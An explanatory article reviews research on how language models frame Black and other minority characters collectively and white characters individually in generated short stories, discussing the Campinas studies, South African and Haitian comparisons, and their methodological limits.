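# Collective and individual framing of racial groups in AI-generated fiction

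## What does it mean to frame a character as a representative of a racial group?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write short stories on request. Researchers have reported that characters from some racial groups appear in these stories mainly as members or representatives of their group, while white characters more often appear as individuals with private aims. This pattern concerns how a story treats its character, so it can occur even when the plot, setting and tone are unobjectionable. Direct evidence is recent and comes mostly from small studies.

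The two summaries below are invented, and they share a plot.

> **Invented story A.** Ruth, a Black woman, opens a bakery on the street where she grew up. She kneads the way her great-grandmother did, with a strength the family learned in harder times. At the opening, she speaks for all the women before her who never had their own shop. Girls from the neighbourhood press against the window, and Ruth knows she can never close the bakery because they are watching. Years later, one of them opens a bakery too.

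> Invented story B. Helen, a white woman, opens a bakery because she is tired of her office. She taught herself to bake on Sunday nights, badly at first. At the opening she is too nervous to make a speech. The shop loses money in its second year. Helen sells it to her assistant, with some relief, and moves to the coast to find out what else she might like.

Nothing in the plot requires the races to fall this way round. Exchange the words "Black" and "white" and both summaries still make sense.

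Story A is an example of collective framing, which presents a character chiefly as a member or representative of a group, with traits, aims and achievements that belong to that group. Story B is an example of individual framing, which presents a character chiefly through personal wishes, choices and inner life. Most characters have something of both. *When Compliments Fail to Flatter* (Siy and Cheryan, 2013), a psychology paper on flattering generalisations, uses a continuum that runs from a person seen as wholly individual to a person wholly subsumed under a social category. Fictional characters can lie anywhere along it.

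### The signs

Six questions help to place a character on that continuum.

| Question | Ruth | Helen |
|---|---|---|
| Where do her strengths come from? | Her great-grandmother and the family's past | Practice on Sunday nights |
| Who benefits from what she does? | The neighbourhood's girls | Helen herself |
| For whom does she speak? | Women who never had a shop | Nobody |
| What does her success mean? | Others like her can do it | She got out of a job she disliked |
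| How does the story end? | A girl follows her example | She is by the sea, undecided |
| May she fail, leave or start again? | No | She does all of these |

*Yet another algorithmic bias* (Bonil, Hashiguti et al., 2025) examines stories about Black and white women written by GPT, LLaMA and the Brazilian model Sabiá. Some show signs of framing Black heroines as representatives of a group. A Black heroine called Ana has strength and determination, "traits she had inherited from her ancestors". A tailor in Lagos works long hours partly to show "the girls in her village" that the world has room for their ambitions. Amara speaks "not just for herself but for the generations before her". White heroines in these stories leave the office, move to small towns and start over. One of them, Eliza, reflects that what she has made "wasn't perfect, but it was hers".

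The girls at Ruth's window introduce role-model duty, a form of collective framing in which a character has to inspire, teach or set an example for others of the same group. Bonil and colleagues write that becoming a role model is "almost a norm" for the Black heroines in their collection. Collective framing doesn't require this duty. If Ruth's story kept the great-grandmother but not the girls, Ruth would still draw her strength from her people but would no longer have to set an example for anyone. The duty also affects the answer to the last question in the table. If other people's hopes rest on the bakery, closing it lets them down, whereas if Helen fails, she loses some money and perhaps some pride.

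A story can contain signs of both collective and individual framing. For example, a baker might use her great-grandmother's recipes, then sell the bakery and move to Lisbon on a whim. Any test needs written coding rules for weighing such cases.

### Family, warmth and negative portrayal

A character's family can feature in the plot without making the framing collective. Eleanor, another of the white heroines in Bonil and colleagues' collection, walks out of a library into the snow with a letter that reveals a love her grandmother had kept hidden. The scene is about family, but the letter concerns one woman's secret, and Eleanor neither takes on a task because of it nor represents a group. The framing depends on whether relatives connect the character to a people or only to the family itself.

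The same distinction helps in reading stories from South Africa. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked four chatbots to continue stories about named characters, some of whom were collecting a school-leaving certificate. Schalk, who has an Afrikaner name, gets a family celebration that evening, then a timetable leading to university and the engineering society. For characters with Black African names, the family's sacrifice tends to drive the story.

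A story can portray communal life and still treat its characters as individuals. McKenna and Tshuma discuss Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person becomes a person through relationships and mutual recognition. A novel written from that view could give its heroine many obligations to others as well as quarrels and mistakes of her own. McKenna and Tshuma read the chatbots' stories as instead portraying African social life from an individualist standpoint, as either deficient or charming. Their interpretation is based on a small set of texts, and they call their findings suggestive. Still, it identifies a real danger: anyone who counts communal themes could end up treating a whole philosophical tradition as a defect.

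Caring traits are easy to mistake for collective framing because care has a beneficiary. If a baker gives away bread at closing time because she cannot bear to see anyone hungry, her generosity is an individual trait. It becomes a sign of collective framing when she helps her own group as one of its members. Jean, a character whose name McKenna and Tshuma chose to be racially ambiguous, is a borderline case. Jean earns three distinctions and then plans free financial-literacy workshops for township families. Whether Jean is framed as a representative of those families or as an individual who wants to help them depends on details of the story.

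Gender also affects how characters are framed, so comparing a Black woman's story with a white man's would mix racial differences with gender differences. McKenna and Tshuma found that, across racial groups, the women's stories centred on feelings and relationships and the men's on plans. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of ageing in generated fiction, cites earlier work in which stories tied female characters to family and appearance and gave them less power than male characters.

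Collective framing can also be entirely positive, as it is with Ruth, who is admirable throughout. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) examined descriptions of imagined people from five racial or ethnic groups, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. On a standard scale of tone from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), the descriptions averaged 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The words typical of Black personas included "strength", "resilience" and "community", and several non-white groups shared "culture" and "heritage". None of the words that distinguished the groups was negative, so a filter for insults would not have caught them. Individual framing can be bleak, and many of the white heroines in Bonil and colleagues' stories start out exhausted and without purpose.

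### How a model fills in a story

Most of the details that carry these signs are absent from the user's request. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the story ends. The probability of a whole story is therefore a product of many small choices:

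P(story | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the successive tokens. The probabilities come from training on very large collections of text and from the developer's later adjustments. The same prompt can yield a different story each time because the software usually draws each token at random, in proportion or nearly in proportion to the probabilities.

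The prompt "Write a short story about a Black woman who opens a bakery" specifies the heroine's race, sex and business. The model has to supply her name, town, reasons, relatives and fate. Each word it generates also depends on the text before it. Once the story mentions a great-grandmother's recipe, sentences about heritage become more likely, and a scene in which she casually sells the bakery to her assistant probably becomes less likely. One early detail can therefore lead to several signs of collective framing.

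An accident in McKenna and Tshuma's study shows how much detail a model adds to a prompt. ChatGPT continued the words "Sioux McKenna got out of bed and..." with an apartment overlooking Central Park in New York, a recurring dream about a mysterious man and a secret meeting. When McKenna, one of the two researchers, had logged in to her own account, the same opening produced a higher-education researcher in Makhanda, South Africa, drinking rooibos tea and thinking about a seminar.

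*Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) uses these gaps on purpose, with under-specified prompts that set a scene and leave the subject matter to the model. It studies sexuality and gender rather than race, but its method can also be applied to race. In one prompt, a friend asks the model's character about holiday plans. When Google's Gemma 3 played a "cis man" (a man who is not transgender), the character talked about ageing parents and a small gathering. When it played a gay man, the character complained about an aunt who had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend".

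### Why one story settles nothing

Both of those replies are plausible, and Ghosal and colleagues say that neither is a problem by itself. They object to a repeated focus on identity for one group and not for the other, so they collected 100 replies to every prompt. Bonil and colleagues take the same position on race. They accept that stories of ancestry and stories of self-discovery may both match the lives of real women, but they criticize how regularly models assign them.

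The claim of asymmetry is about rates, so a single pair of stories can neither prove nor disprove it. Suppose a model frames half of all heroines collectively, whatever their race. If it writes one story about a Black woman and one about a white woman, a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5) it will frame the Black heroine collectively, like Ruth, and the white one individually, like Helen, even though the model has no asymmetry. A model that frames 80% of Black heroines and 20% of white ones collectively will still produce the reverse pair 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and in another 32% of pairs the two heroines will have the same framing.

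A difference in rates might also be realistic. Ghosal and colleagues accept this for some subjects. They note that queer employees in India are more likely than others to face discrimination at work, and that generated stories about the workplace can reasonably reflect this. But they argue that in a neutral setting the range of topics should be similar for everyone. This is persuasive for holiday plans, but it assumes that people's lives are in fact alike in the settings Ghosal and colleagues call neutral. That assumption would have to be checked for bakers too before deciding whether an asymmetry in stories about them is justified.

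### Marked and unmarked identities

Ruth and Helen differ partly in what readers take for granted. People name a marked identity and treat it as notable, while they assume an unmarked identity as the default and leave it unstated. Cheng and colleagues explain that the terms come from grammar, where the English plural is marked because it usually has an added -s, and the singular is unmarked because it has no ending. Later scholars extended the idea to social categories. In 1982 the linguist Linda Waugh observed that American texts often label non-white people by race and usually mention white people without a label.

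An unmarked character has no group to represent, so few readers would take the sale of Helen's shop as a comment on white bakers in general.

Adding the word "white" to a prompt marks the identity in language, but white may still be the default. Cheng and colleagues generated 30 stories for each of 15 combinations of race and gender, naming the group in every prompt. Apart from explicit descriptors, only the neutral words "town" and "shop" distinguished the unmarked groups' stories. Stories about marked groups, especially women of colour, were distinguished by words such as "determined" and "dreams".

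The default can also apply when a prompt names no race. McKenna and Tshuma included the name Jo-Anne Mitchell, which sounds English but doesn't clearly signal race. The resulting stories were warm, forward-looking and closer to those for white-sounding names than to those for Black African ones. They tentatively infer that the models treat such a name as white, though one name cannot establish this. The identity that counts as unmarked also varies from place to place, and Cheng and colleagues chose whiteness as the default because they were studying English-language models trained largely on the web.

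### Positive stereotypes and representational harm

Ruth's inherited strength may look like a compliment. Psychologists call flattering generalisations of this kind positive stereotypes, which *Positive Stereotypes Are Pervasive and Powerful* (Czopp, Kay and Cheryan, 2015) defines as "subjectively favorable beliefs about social groups". Examples include the beliefs that Asians are good at maths and that women are nurturing. Positive stereotypes often accompany collective framing, but either can occur without the other. An Asian American accountant who is brilliant with figures and quits to go sailing fits a positive stereotype but has an individual story. If a whole neighbourhood treats a disorganised, bad-tempered baker as its representative, her story is collective even though it contains no positive stereotype.

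Siy and Cheryan also distinguish between a group identity that people claim for themselves, which can be a source of self-esteem and belonging, and one that others impose on them. A fictional character cannot claim an identity, so even when Ruth speaks proudly for the women before her, the pride comes from whoever or whatever produced the text. The closest equivalent is when a user asks for such a story about their own community.

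Representational harm is harm done by how a group is portrayed, rather than by denying its members a job, a loan or another good. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces the distinction to 2017 work by Solon Barocas and colleagues. Short stories don't allocate such goods, so if collective framing does harm directly, it does so by affecting what people believe about a group and where the group stands in society. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) lists several kinds of representational harm, including the reinforcement of "essentialist" categories, which treat a group as if all its members shared a fixed inner nature.

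Scholars disagree about where the harm takes place. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* that it occurs when an output further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, which can happen as soon as a system generates the text. Other researchers, whose work they discuss, locate the harm in the effects on people's minds. Ruth's story could do harm before anyone read it on the first view, but not on the second.

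Corvi and colleagues also hold that stereotyping can be positive, negative or neutral. Their catalogue of harmful acts includes caricaturing an individual as a member of a group, and they class glorification, such as calling a group "so brave in the face of so much adversity", as demeaning. Both entries come close to collective framing. But they classify particular acts of language, and they say they have not taken an approach based on distributions. Ruth's story contains no sentence about what all Black women are like. A critic who wanted to place it under either heading would have to argue that many such stories together imply a general claim that isn't stated in any one of them.

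## How do generated stories about Black and white women differ?

Two studies from the University of Campinas in Brazil directly compare generated stories about Black and white women. In *Yet another algorithmic bias*, the source of Ana, Amara and Eliza above, Bonil and colleagues read 82 stories closely. For a second study, members of the same team generated 2,100 stories, sorted them by computer and read 18. In both studies, the researchers concluded that Black heroines tend to act within and for a community, while white heroines tend to look for personal fulfilment. Neither study reliably measures how often this happens.

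### Eighty-two stories

The project began with a concern that pupils were using chatbots in schools with little scrutiny. Bonil and colleagues first asked ChatGPT for a short story about a bank robbery, a genre on the syllabus at the time, without mentioning race. When they asked what the characters might look like, ChatGPT described three men with dark or tanned skin and a light-skinned woman, and added that her appearance would "contrast with criminal activity".

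In the main study, the researchers specified race in the prompt, asking in Portuguese or English, "Write a short story about a Black woman" or "a white woman". They typed it into public chat pages, as a pupil would, so they could not control the models' settings. Of the 82 stories, GPT models wrote 38, Sabiá models 30 and Meta's LLaMA models 14. There are 48 stories in Portuguese and 34 in English. The researchers expected the short story, a loose and open form, to give the models room for variety.

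Bonil and colleagues collected only 82 stories across seven model versions, two languages and two races, an average of about three for each of the 28 combinations. They count the versions as seven models, but one is GPT-4o with Canvas, an editing window that opens beside the chat, so there are six distinct models. They do not say how many of the stories are about Black women.

### Reading in five steps

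Bonil and colleagues use discourse analysis, which examines how a text's wording draws on what a society has already said about its subject. They follow the French theorist Michel Pêcheux, who held that words take their meaning from the social and historical conditions in which people use them. On this view, "strength" has a different meaning in a story about a weightlifter than in a story about a woman whose ancestors were slaves, and counting the word would not show that difference.

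The reading went through five steps:

1. The analyst read the whole collection and noted the main themes.
2. The analyst extracted "discursive sequences", passages that are usually longer than a sentence and carry a coherent theme.
3. The analyst compared these passages across stories, models and languages, looking for meanings that kept returning.
4. From the comparison came a few "reference" sequences, each standing for one of the commonest meanings.
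5. The team connected the reference sequences to history and to racial and gender hierarchies.

The role-model finding illustrates these steps. In one LLaMA story, the heroine knows that other people "needed role models" to show them they could reach their goals, whatever their colour or origin. The analyst extracted this passage and compared it with others, including one from GPT-4 in which a woman expects to tell her children and grandchildren about her struggle. The reference sequence for the theme comes from a Sabiá story about Yara, who practises capoeira, a Brazilian martial art, and whose legacy "would continue to inspire". In the last step, Bonil and colleagues argue that such passages place a general expectation on everyone who shares the heroine's race.

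One of their examples, "Black Woman Inspires Hope," is the title of a chat with GPT-4, not part of a story. It shows how the software summarized the conversation, so it is weaker evidence of how the model treats a character.

One analyst did the main reading, and a group of linguists and computer scientists discussed and checked it. Bonil and colleagues accept that other analysts might read the stories differently, which they regard as normal for interpretive work. They contrast their approach with Fitzsimons, Gerber and Long's study of generated college admission essays, which used a coding scheme and checked that coders agreed. They also state their political commitments openly. This helps a reader judge the work, but an analyst who expects to find ancestry may still notice it sooner in a story about a Black woman. The stories name the heroine's race, and the team describes no attempt to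 hide it from the analyst.

### Ancestry, inspiration and resilience

Bonil and colleagues found three themes in the stories about Black women. One of them, ancestry, appears in what they write is "almost all" of the stories. In a Sabiá-3 story from August 2024, the heroine decides to take part in an event "not just for herself, but for all the silenced voices". In a GPT-4o story from October, a character named Amara speaks "not just for herself" but for earlier and later generations. The two models, made by different companies, produced nearly the same sentence from prompts that did not mention history or politics.

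Inspiration is the theme closest to role-model duty. One of several heroines called Ana is a teacher who becomes a role model for her community and uses "her voice to empower other women". Ana takes on this duty willingly, while Yara is given it by the narrator, who praises her in the closing lines. For Amina, in a GPT-4o story, the duty is a burden, and her grandmother's hopes test her more than prejudice or exhaustion. Bonil and colleagues classify the passage about Amina as resilience. It could also count as a sign of individual framing, since her doubt about whether she can meet the expectation is part of her inner life.

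The third theme is resilience, meaning strength in the face of racism and other hardship. The team finds it in most of the stories about Black women. In one, white strangers surround Ana on her way home from work, insult her and throw stones, and she answers them with her head high. Other stories are vaguer about the hardship. Reyna navigates by the stars and her grandmother's stories of resilience, and an older woman tells another heroine that life tests people but she is "still standing".

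In the stone-throwing scene, the attackers believe that "their racial superiority" entitles them to violence. Bonil and colleagues object that the model should have added a word such as "supposedly". This criticism seems too strict, because the sentence reports what the attackers think and the story plainly sides with Ana. Their broader complaint is more convincing, because nothing in the prompt called for a racist attack and no comparable scene appears among the passages they quote about white women.

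### Self-discovery, new beginnings and belonging

The white heroines in the collection usually begin with a comfortable but unsatisfying life. Bonil and colleagues describe a common plot in which a woman with a busy city job, tired and lacking purpose, travels to a historic town, takes up art or moves closer to nature. In a LLaMA story, Emily leaves her office job, studies fine art, sells paintings at a local gallery and comes to feel "like a complete person". In a GPT-4o story, Emma finds in nature "a sense of belonging, not just to this place, but to herself".

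Belonging is an individual theme in Emma's story, though it might sound like a collective one. She belongs to a place and to herself, not to a group, and she owes no one anything for having found her home.

Clara, from Sabiá-2, is a less typical case. In a quiet moment she feels grateful to be alive and reflects that every person, whatever their skin colour, has their own history and beauty. The word "white" in the prompt may well have led to this thought, but the thought is about humanity in general, whereas the word "Black" often led to remarks about Black people.

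The themes for white women overlap. Bonil and colleagues quote the end of Eliza's story, in which she settles in a small town by the sea, twice, once as an example of a new beginning and again as an example of belonging. They say the two themes are intertwined, but counting them separately would count Eliza twice. The paper also provides less published support for the themes about white heroines, quoting six different passages about them and roughly twice as many about Black heroines.

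### Grandmothers and starting over

Grandmothers appear in stories about both Black and white women. In GPT-4o's story about Amara, the Black heroine gathers her courage around her "like that quilt" and feels beside her at every step the grandmother who used to tell her that their roots went deep. Eleanor, the white heroine with the hidden love letter, also thinks tenderly of her grandmother. Bonil and colleagues point out that Amara's grandmother connects her to a people and its past, while Eleanor's leaves her with a private memory. Close reading can show this difference, which a program that counted the word "grandmother" could miss.

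The paper claims that when ancestry comes up in the white women's stories, it stays separate from any shared history. The paper compares only these two passages side by side, so the strength of the comparison depends on how typical Amara and Eleanor are.

Bonil and colleagues also write that white women in the stories often have the "narrative privilege" of starting over, while Black women rarely do. Emily, for example, changes careers and Eliza moves to another town, and neither has to explain herself to the people she leaves.

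The tailor in Lagos also left home for the city, at eighteen and full of dreams, and she "wanted to make something of herself". The same sentence goes on to mention the younger cousins and village girls she hopes to encourage. Black heroines in the generated stories do sometimes leave home and pursue private ambitions, then, but unlike Eliza, the tailor leaves partly for the sake of those who stayed. A coder who asked only whether the heroine starts a new life would miss that difference.

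### English and Portuguese

Changing the prompt language affected the three model families differently. The LLaMA models sometimes answered a Portuguese prompt in English, and Bonil and colleagues excluded stories that mixed the two languages. Switching the prompt to English did not change the structure of LLaMA's stories. Sabiá, which its developer adapted to Portuguese, described Brazilian life in both languages, often with nearly the same plot. Yara's home, for example, is the Brazilian city of Salvador. The GPT models' stories varied more between languages.

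The clearest difference is geographical. When asked in English for a story about a Black woman, GPT-4o often set it in Africa, especially in Nigeria or on the coast, and often gave the heroine an African name. Its Portuguese stories seldom made such an explicit link to Africa. An English-speaking user who had a Black woman from Manchester or Atlanta in mind could therefore get a story about a woman from a Nigerian fishing village.

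African village settings could add to the collective framing in the English stories, because a village already provides the heroine with a community. But the setting can't explain all of that framing, because ancestry and the duty to be a role model also recur in the Portuguese stories, including those set in Brazil.

Bonil and colleagues compare the Portuguese and English stories only briefly and leave a fuller comparison to later work. They generated the Portuguese stories first, and the GPT passages they quote come from GPT-4 in May 2024 for Portuguese and GPT-4o in October for English. Differences between the languages could therefore partly reflect differences between the models. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), a multilingual study of generated stories, avoids some of this problem by combining eight languages with its other conditions in every possible way. This design makes it possible to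 separate the effect of the language from the effect of the culture named in the prompt.

### The missing counts

Bonil and colleagues never count their themes. They write "almost all", "most", "often" and "rarely", and a claim about asymmetry needs two rates.

Counts would have helped show whether the difference could be due to chance. Suppose 41 of the stories were about Black women and 41 about white women. If ancestry appeared in 37 of the first set and 10 of the second (90% and 24%), chance would be a very poor explanation for the gap. If it appeared in 25 and 18 (61% and 44%), the gap could plausibly be due to chance. Eighty-two stories are therefore enough to establish a large difference. The phrase "almost all" suggests a large difference, but there is no matching figure for the stories about white women, where ancestry also appears.

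The paper limits its findings to this collection and to models that were publicly available in 2023 and 2024, and warns that later models may behave quite differently. The quotations show that several models from different companies could produce the same kind of story about a Black woman from a one-line request, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Two thousand stories from one small model

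*Clustering Discourses* (Bonil, Gondim and colleagues, 2025) studies the same contrast at about 25 times the scale, but with one model instead of a range of models. All 2,100 stories are in Portuguese and come from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with about three billion parameters.

Half of the prompts included a name, as in "Write a short story about a Black woman named…" or the same prompt with "white". The team took the most popular name from each of 105 countries and used each name five times for each race, producing 1,050 stories (105 × 5 × 2). The other half gave no name, and the team ran these 525 times for each race, producing another 1,050.

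In their earlier work, the researchers noticed that the names a model picks for its characters affect the rest of the story. If a model names its Black heroine Amina, for example, it may set the story in Nigeria, and the name would then partly explain why the story differs from one about Emma. In the first half of the new collection, the Black and white heroines share the same names, so names can't explain the differences there. In the second half, the model could still choose the names. The paper reports the results for the two halves together, so a reader cannot tell whether fixing the names made the contrast smaller.

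This time the team also controlled the settings. They used a temperature of 0.8, which changes the probability of each possible next token as follows:

P′(w) = P(w)^(1/0.8) ÷ the sum of P(v)^(1/0.8) over all tokens v

If a model gave "grandmother" a probability of 80% and "boss" 20%, this adjustment would change them to about 85% and 15%. The team also set top-p to 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches 90%. Both settings are ordinary choices and apply equally to both races, but they favour common continuations, so stock plots appear somewhat more often than they would under the model's unadjusted probabilities.

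### What the classifier learned

To compare 2,100 stories without reading them all, the team turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts getting similar numbers. They used BGE-M3, a program that produces 1,024 numbers per story and can handle many languages.

Bonil and colleagues then checked whether the embeddings contained enough information to tell the two sets of stories apart. They used a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two groups of points. They divided the 2,100 stories into five equal parts, trained the program on four (1,680 stories) and tested it on the fifth (420), and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They did this for every combination of three types of boundary and five levels of strictness about errors, for 75 training runs in all.

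The program correctly guessed the heroine's race in 94.89% of cases on average, with a spread of 4.31 percentage points. Random guessing would score 50%. Some versions reached 100%, and even with a weaker type of boundary, the program scored 86.69%.

These figures may show only that the stories mention the heroine's race, even though they look like strong evidence that the model tells different stories about Black and white women. The prompts contain the word *negra* or *branca*, and the stories often repeat it. Bonil and colleagues describe no step that removes racial words before the program computes the embeddings. Their charts of frequent words in the stories about Black women still include "Black woman" and "skin". In one story they quote, the heroine's title is *Rainha Negra* (Black Queen), so the racial word recurs whenever the narrator names her.

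A simple rule could label a story as being about a Black woman if it contains *mulher negra* and about a white woman otherwise. This rule might do well even if every story had the same plot, so the reported accuracy does not show whether the plots differ, or by how much.

The researchers used this test only to confirm that the embeddings represented the stories well enough for the next stage, not to measure collective framing. But embeddings that mainly record the racial label would also pass, so the test gives little assurance that these embeddings capture how the stories frame the women.

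The *Short Stories Dataset* (2025) makes all of the stories available, with the prompt, the name and the heroine's race for each, so other researchers can test whether the program relied on racial words. They can mask those words, compute new embeddings and train the program again. If accuracy fell to nearly 50%, that would show the program had relied on them. If accuracy stayed high, the stories would differ in some other way, though the difference could be in setting or genre rather than collective framing.

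### Overcoming, myth and self-discovery

For the next stage the team used a clustering program, which groups similar texts without being told the heroine's race. They tried several programs and settings and kept the combination with the highest variance ratio, which compares the distance between groups with the spread inside them:

Variance ratio = (B ÷ (k − 1)) ÷ (W ÷ (n − k))

Here B measures how far the groups lie from the centre of the whole collection, W measures how scattered the texts are within their groups, k is the number of groups and n is the number of texts. The winning program, DBSCAN, scored 114.41. It groups densely packed points and leaves out isolated ones as outliers. The score has no fixed maximum, so it shows only that this grouping scored higher than the alternatives the team tried, not that the stories fall naturally into three kinds.

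DBSCAN found three clusters. Bonil and colleagues give the racial make-up of each one.

| Group | About Black women | About white women | Typical story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcoming | 98% | 2% | A woman defeats hardship and helps her community |
| Myth | 100% | 0% | A queen, healer or priestess saves her people |
| Self-discovery | 2% | 98% | A restless woman finds a purpose, often in art |
| Outliers | 53% | 47% | The team did not select any for reading |

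The team chose six stories from each of the three clusters. Three were the most typical, with the smallest average distance to the rest of the cluster, and three were the least typical. Including both kinds was sensible because it guards against describing a cluster only by its most typical stories. Three analysts then read the 18 stories using much the same method as in the first study.

The stories in the overcoming cluster are realistic. Their heroines face racism, poverty or sexism and become doctors, teachers or community leaders through hard work. One heroine, Aisha, ends up "respected and beloved" in her community, having proved that "one person can make a difference".

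Aisha's story shows signs of both kinds of framing. Her community benefits from what she does, which suggests collective framing. But her pure heart and determination are individual traits, and the lesson is about what one person can do. Bonil and colleagues describe the plots in this cluster as "individual overcoming", so counting the stories in it would not show how often Llama frames Black women collectively.

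The myth cluster is further from everyday life. Its heroines have magical powers, often learned from older women, and save their communities through rituals or pacts with spirits. One heroine, the Black Queen, rules a city called Azura and drives off an invading army with storms and fires. The first study reported no such group of legends, and their appearance here may result from the tendencies of a small model. The model's prose is rough in places. As an example of its incoherent phrasing, the researchers cite the queen's ability to make it "rain or dry" with a movement of her hand.

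The self-discovery cluster resembles the white women's stories in the first study. Sophia, one of its heroines, has a stable career and a quiet life but feels restless. She travels, adapts to new people and finds "a new purpose" in sharing her art with the world. Other heroines discover a gift or experience a love that changes them. The obstacles lie mostly within the heroine, who feels that something is missing.

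The racial label might also have influenced the clusters, because the program used the same embeddings. But if the stories differed only in the words *negra* and *branca*, the program would have had no basis for splitting the stories about Black women into two groups, one of realistic hardship and one of legend. That split must come from something else in the texts.

The white protagonists in the overcoming cluster support the same conclusion. They make up only 2% of it, but the analysts report that their plots, too, often consist of structural obstacles that the heroine overcomes. These stories were grouped with Aisha's despite the racial word in their prompts. They also show that Llama can write a white woman into a story of social hardship, just as the 2% of Black heroines in the self-discovery cluster show that it can write a Black woman into a story of private searching. The remaining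 difference is one of frequency, which is harder to measure from the published figures than it first appears.

### How large are the clusters?

Of the stories in the self-discovery cluster, 98% are about white women. The share of all stories about white women that fall in this cluster is a different figure, which readers can't calculate because Bonil and colleagues don't report the size of each cluster or the number of outliers.

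The published percentages are consistent with very different answers. The two columns of sizes below are invented, and both fit the reported percentages, the total of 2,100 stories and the equal split by race.

| | If few stories are outliers | If most stories are outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming | 793 | 73 |
| Myth | 200 | 20 |
| Self-discovery | 1,007 | 207 |
| Outliers | 100 | 1,800 |
| Share of white women's stories in self-discovery | 94% | 19% |
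| Share of Black women's stories in overcoming or myth | 93% | 9% |

In the first case, nearly every story follows the plot for its heroine's race. In the second, most stories belong to no cluster and the outliers are almost evenly divided by race, so the sharp contrast would describe only a minority of Llama's stories. The study doesn't show what happens in the outliers, because the analysts didn't read any. They could include a Black woman who sells her shop and moves to the coast, or many more characters like Aisha. Someone could determine which case is correct by rerunning the clustering on the public dataset.

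The charts of frequent words give the close reading some independent support because they cover all the stories about each group, not only the 18 that the analysts read. Frequent words for Black heroines include "community", "leader", "discrimination" and "never gave up", while those for white heroines include "creativity", "soul", "purpose" and "discovery". The adjectives for Black women include "wise", "magical" and "mysterious", and those for white women include "anxious", "hesitant" and "sad". Llama's white heroines seem to show more weakness. The lists also overlap, with the Portuguese words for "courageous" and "determined" appearing on both. Bonil and colleagues give no frequencies and warn that the same word can mean different things in different stories, so the charts cannot replace the close reading.

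### The evidence from newer models

All of the models in the two studies date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones. For example, *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) presents a new generation of the Brazilian models. It describes tests on six kinds of task, including conversation, Brazilian law and the use of software tools, but none on how the models portray people in fiction.

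No one appears to have published a replication of either Bonil study on models released in 2026, so it is unknown whether today's leading models still write this way about Black and white women, or how often. Better prose alone would not show that they have stopped, since in the first study GPT-4o wrote some of the most polished stories and also some of the clearest examples of collective framing.

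The closest later work is a South African study by McKenna and Tshuma. Between September 2025 and February 2026, they collected 96 stories, one for each combination of twelve names, two story openings and four chatbots. Some of the results resemble the Brazilian ones. ChatGPT's Mthokozisi Sithole, who has a Zulu name, straightens his bed as his grandmother taught him and carries a notebook of poems, business ideas and goals that seem too large. The Afrikaner characters, by contrast, have university places and career plans.

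But all three Afrikaner characters are men, so part of the apparent racial difference may come from the chatbots' tendency to give plans to male characters. One of the Black women in the study also breaks the pattern, because her troubles are personal and she does not represent a group. She is Nompilo Tshuma, in a story by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and her plot centres on a text message from a former lover. McKenna and Tshuma fairly criticise the story for giving the character no career or plans.

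The duty to be a role model also appears in generated text other than fiction. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) examined interviews that models invented in the voices of African American English speakers. The researchers read ten interviews from each set and found that in many, the speaker stressed giving back to the community through activism or mentoring. One imagined speaker had joined "mentoring programs for young Black girls", much as Ruth keeps her bakery open for the girls at the window. The finding concerns imitations of Black speakers, so it can't show whether the models would give a white speaker the same duty.

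## Which other groups are framed this way?

In AI-generated stories, some characters other than Black women also have a duty to be role models, but the evidence consists of scattered examples. Researchers have quoted stories in which a Haitian man, a Native American student and a Palestinian heroine inspire their communities, but they have not counted how often characters from these groups do so compared with white characters. The largest studies of other groups instead report that models tend to cast minority characters as needing help and white characters as providing it.

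### Haitian and French characters

In *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole*, Clervilsson and Guo (2026) compared AI-generated stories about Haitian and French characters. They wrote the prompts in Haitian Creole and used a medium-sized model from the French company Mistral, because most of the models they tried could produce only a few coherent sentences in that language.

A typical prompt asks for a 500-word story about a day in the life of "a character named Dieudonné, who is Haitian". The prompt for a French character changes only the name and nationality. The names come from two lists of 150. Two other sets of prompts replace the name and nationality with a dish the character eats, such as millet with beans, or a band the character listens to.

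The same Mistral model then listed five adjectives for each story. Clervilsson and Guo calculated a z-score for every adjective, which is high when the word goes with one group more than its overall frequency would predict. These are some of the words that scored highest:

| The prompt gives | Haitian stories | French stories |
|---|---|---|
| A name and nationality | hardworking, resilient, generous, devoted | melancholic, reserved, methodical, independent |
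| A dish | resourceful, resilient, weak, desperate | delicate, nostalgic, thoughtful, gourmet |
| A band | hardworking, determined, strong, joyful | melancholic, dreamy, calm, free |

Clervilsson and Guo conclude that the model makes Haitian characters admirable for overcoming adversity but gives French characters a wider range of personalities and lives. In one story they quote, Wilson, who is Haitian, washes with water from a container, puts on a worn-out shirt and broken shoes, and leaves home with a small bag of coarse salt. In another, Hugo, who is French, has a slight headache after watching a film on his sofa and drinks black coffee standing up.

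This is a stereotype of hardship and resilience, not collective framing. Wilson is poor, but he doesn't represent a group. "Generous" and "devoted" could point to a duty towards other Haitians, but a list of adjectives doesn't show whom the characters are generous or devoted to. The lists also overlap more than the summary suggests, since "independent" is also typical of Haitian characters when the prompt mentions a dish or a band.

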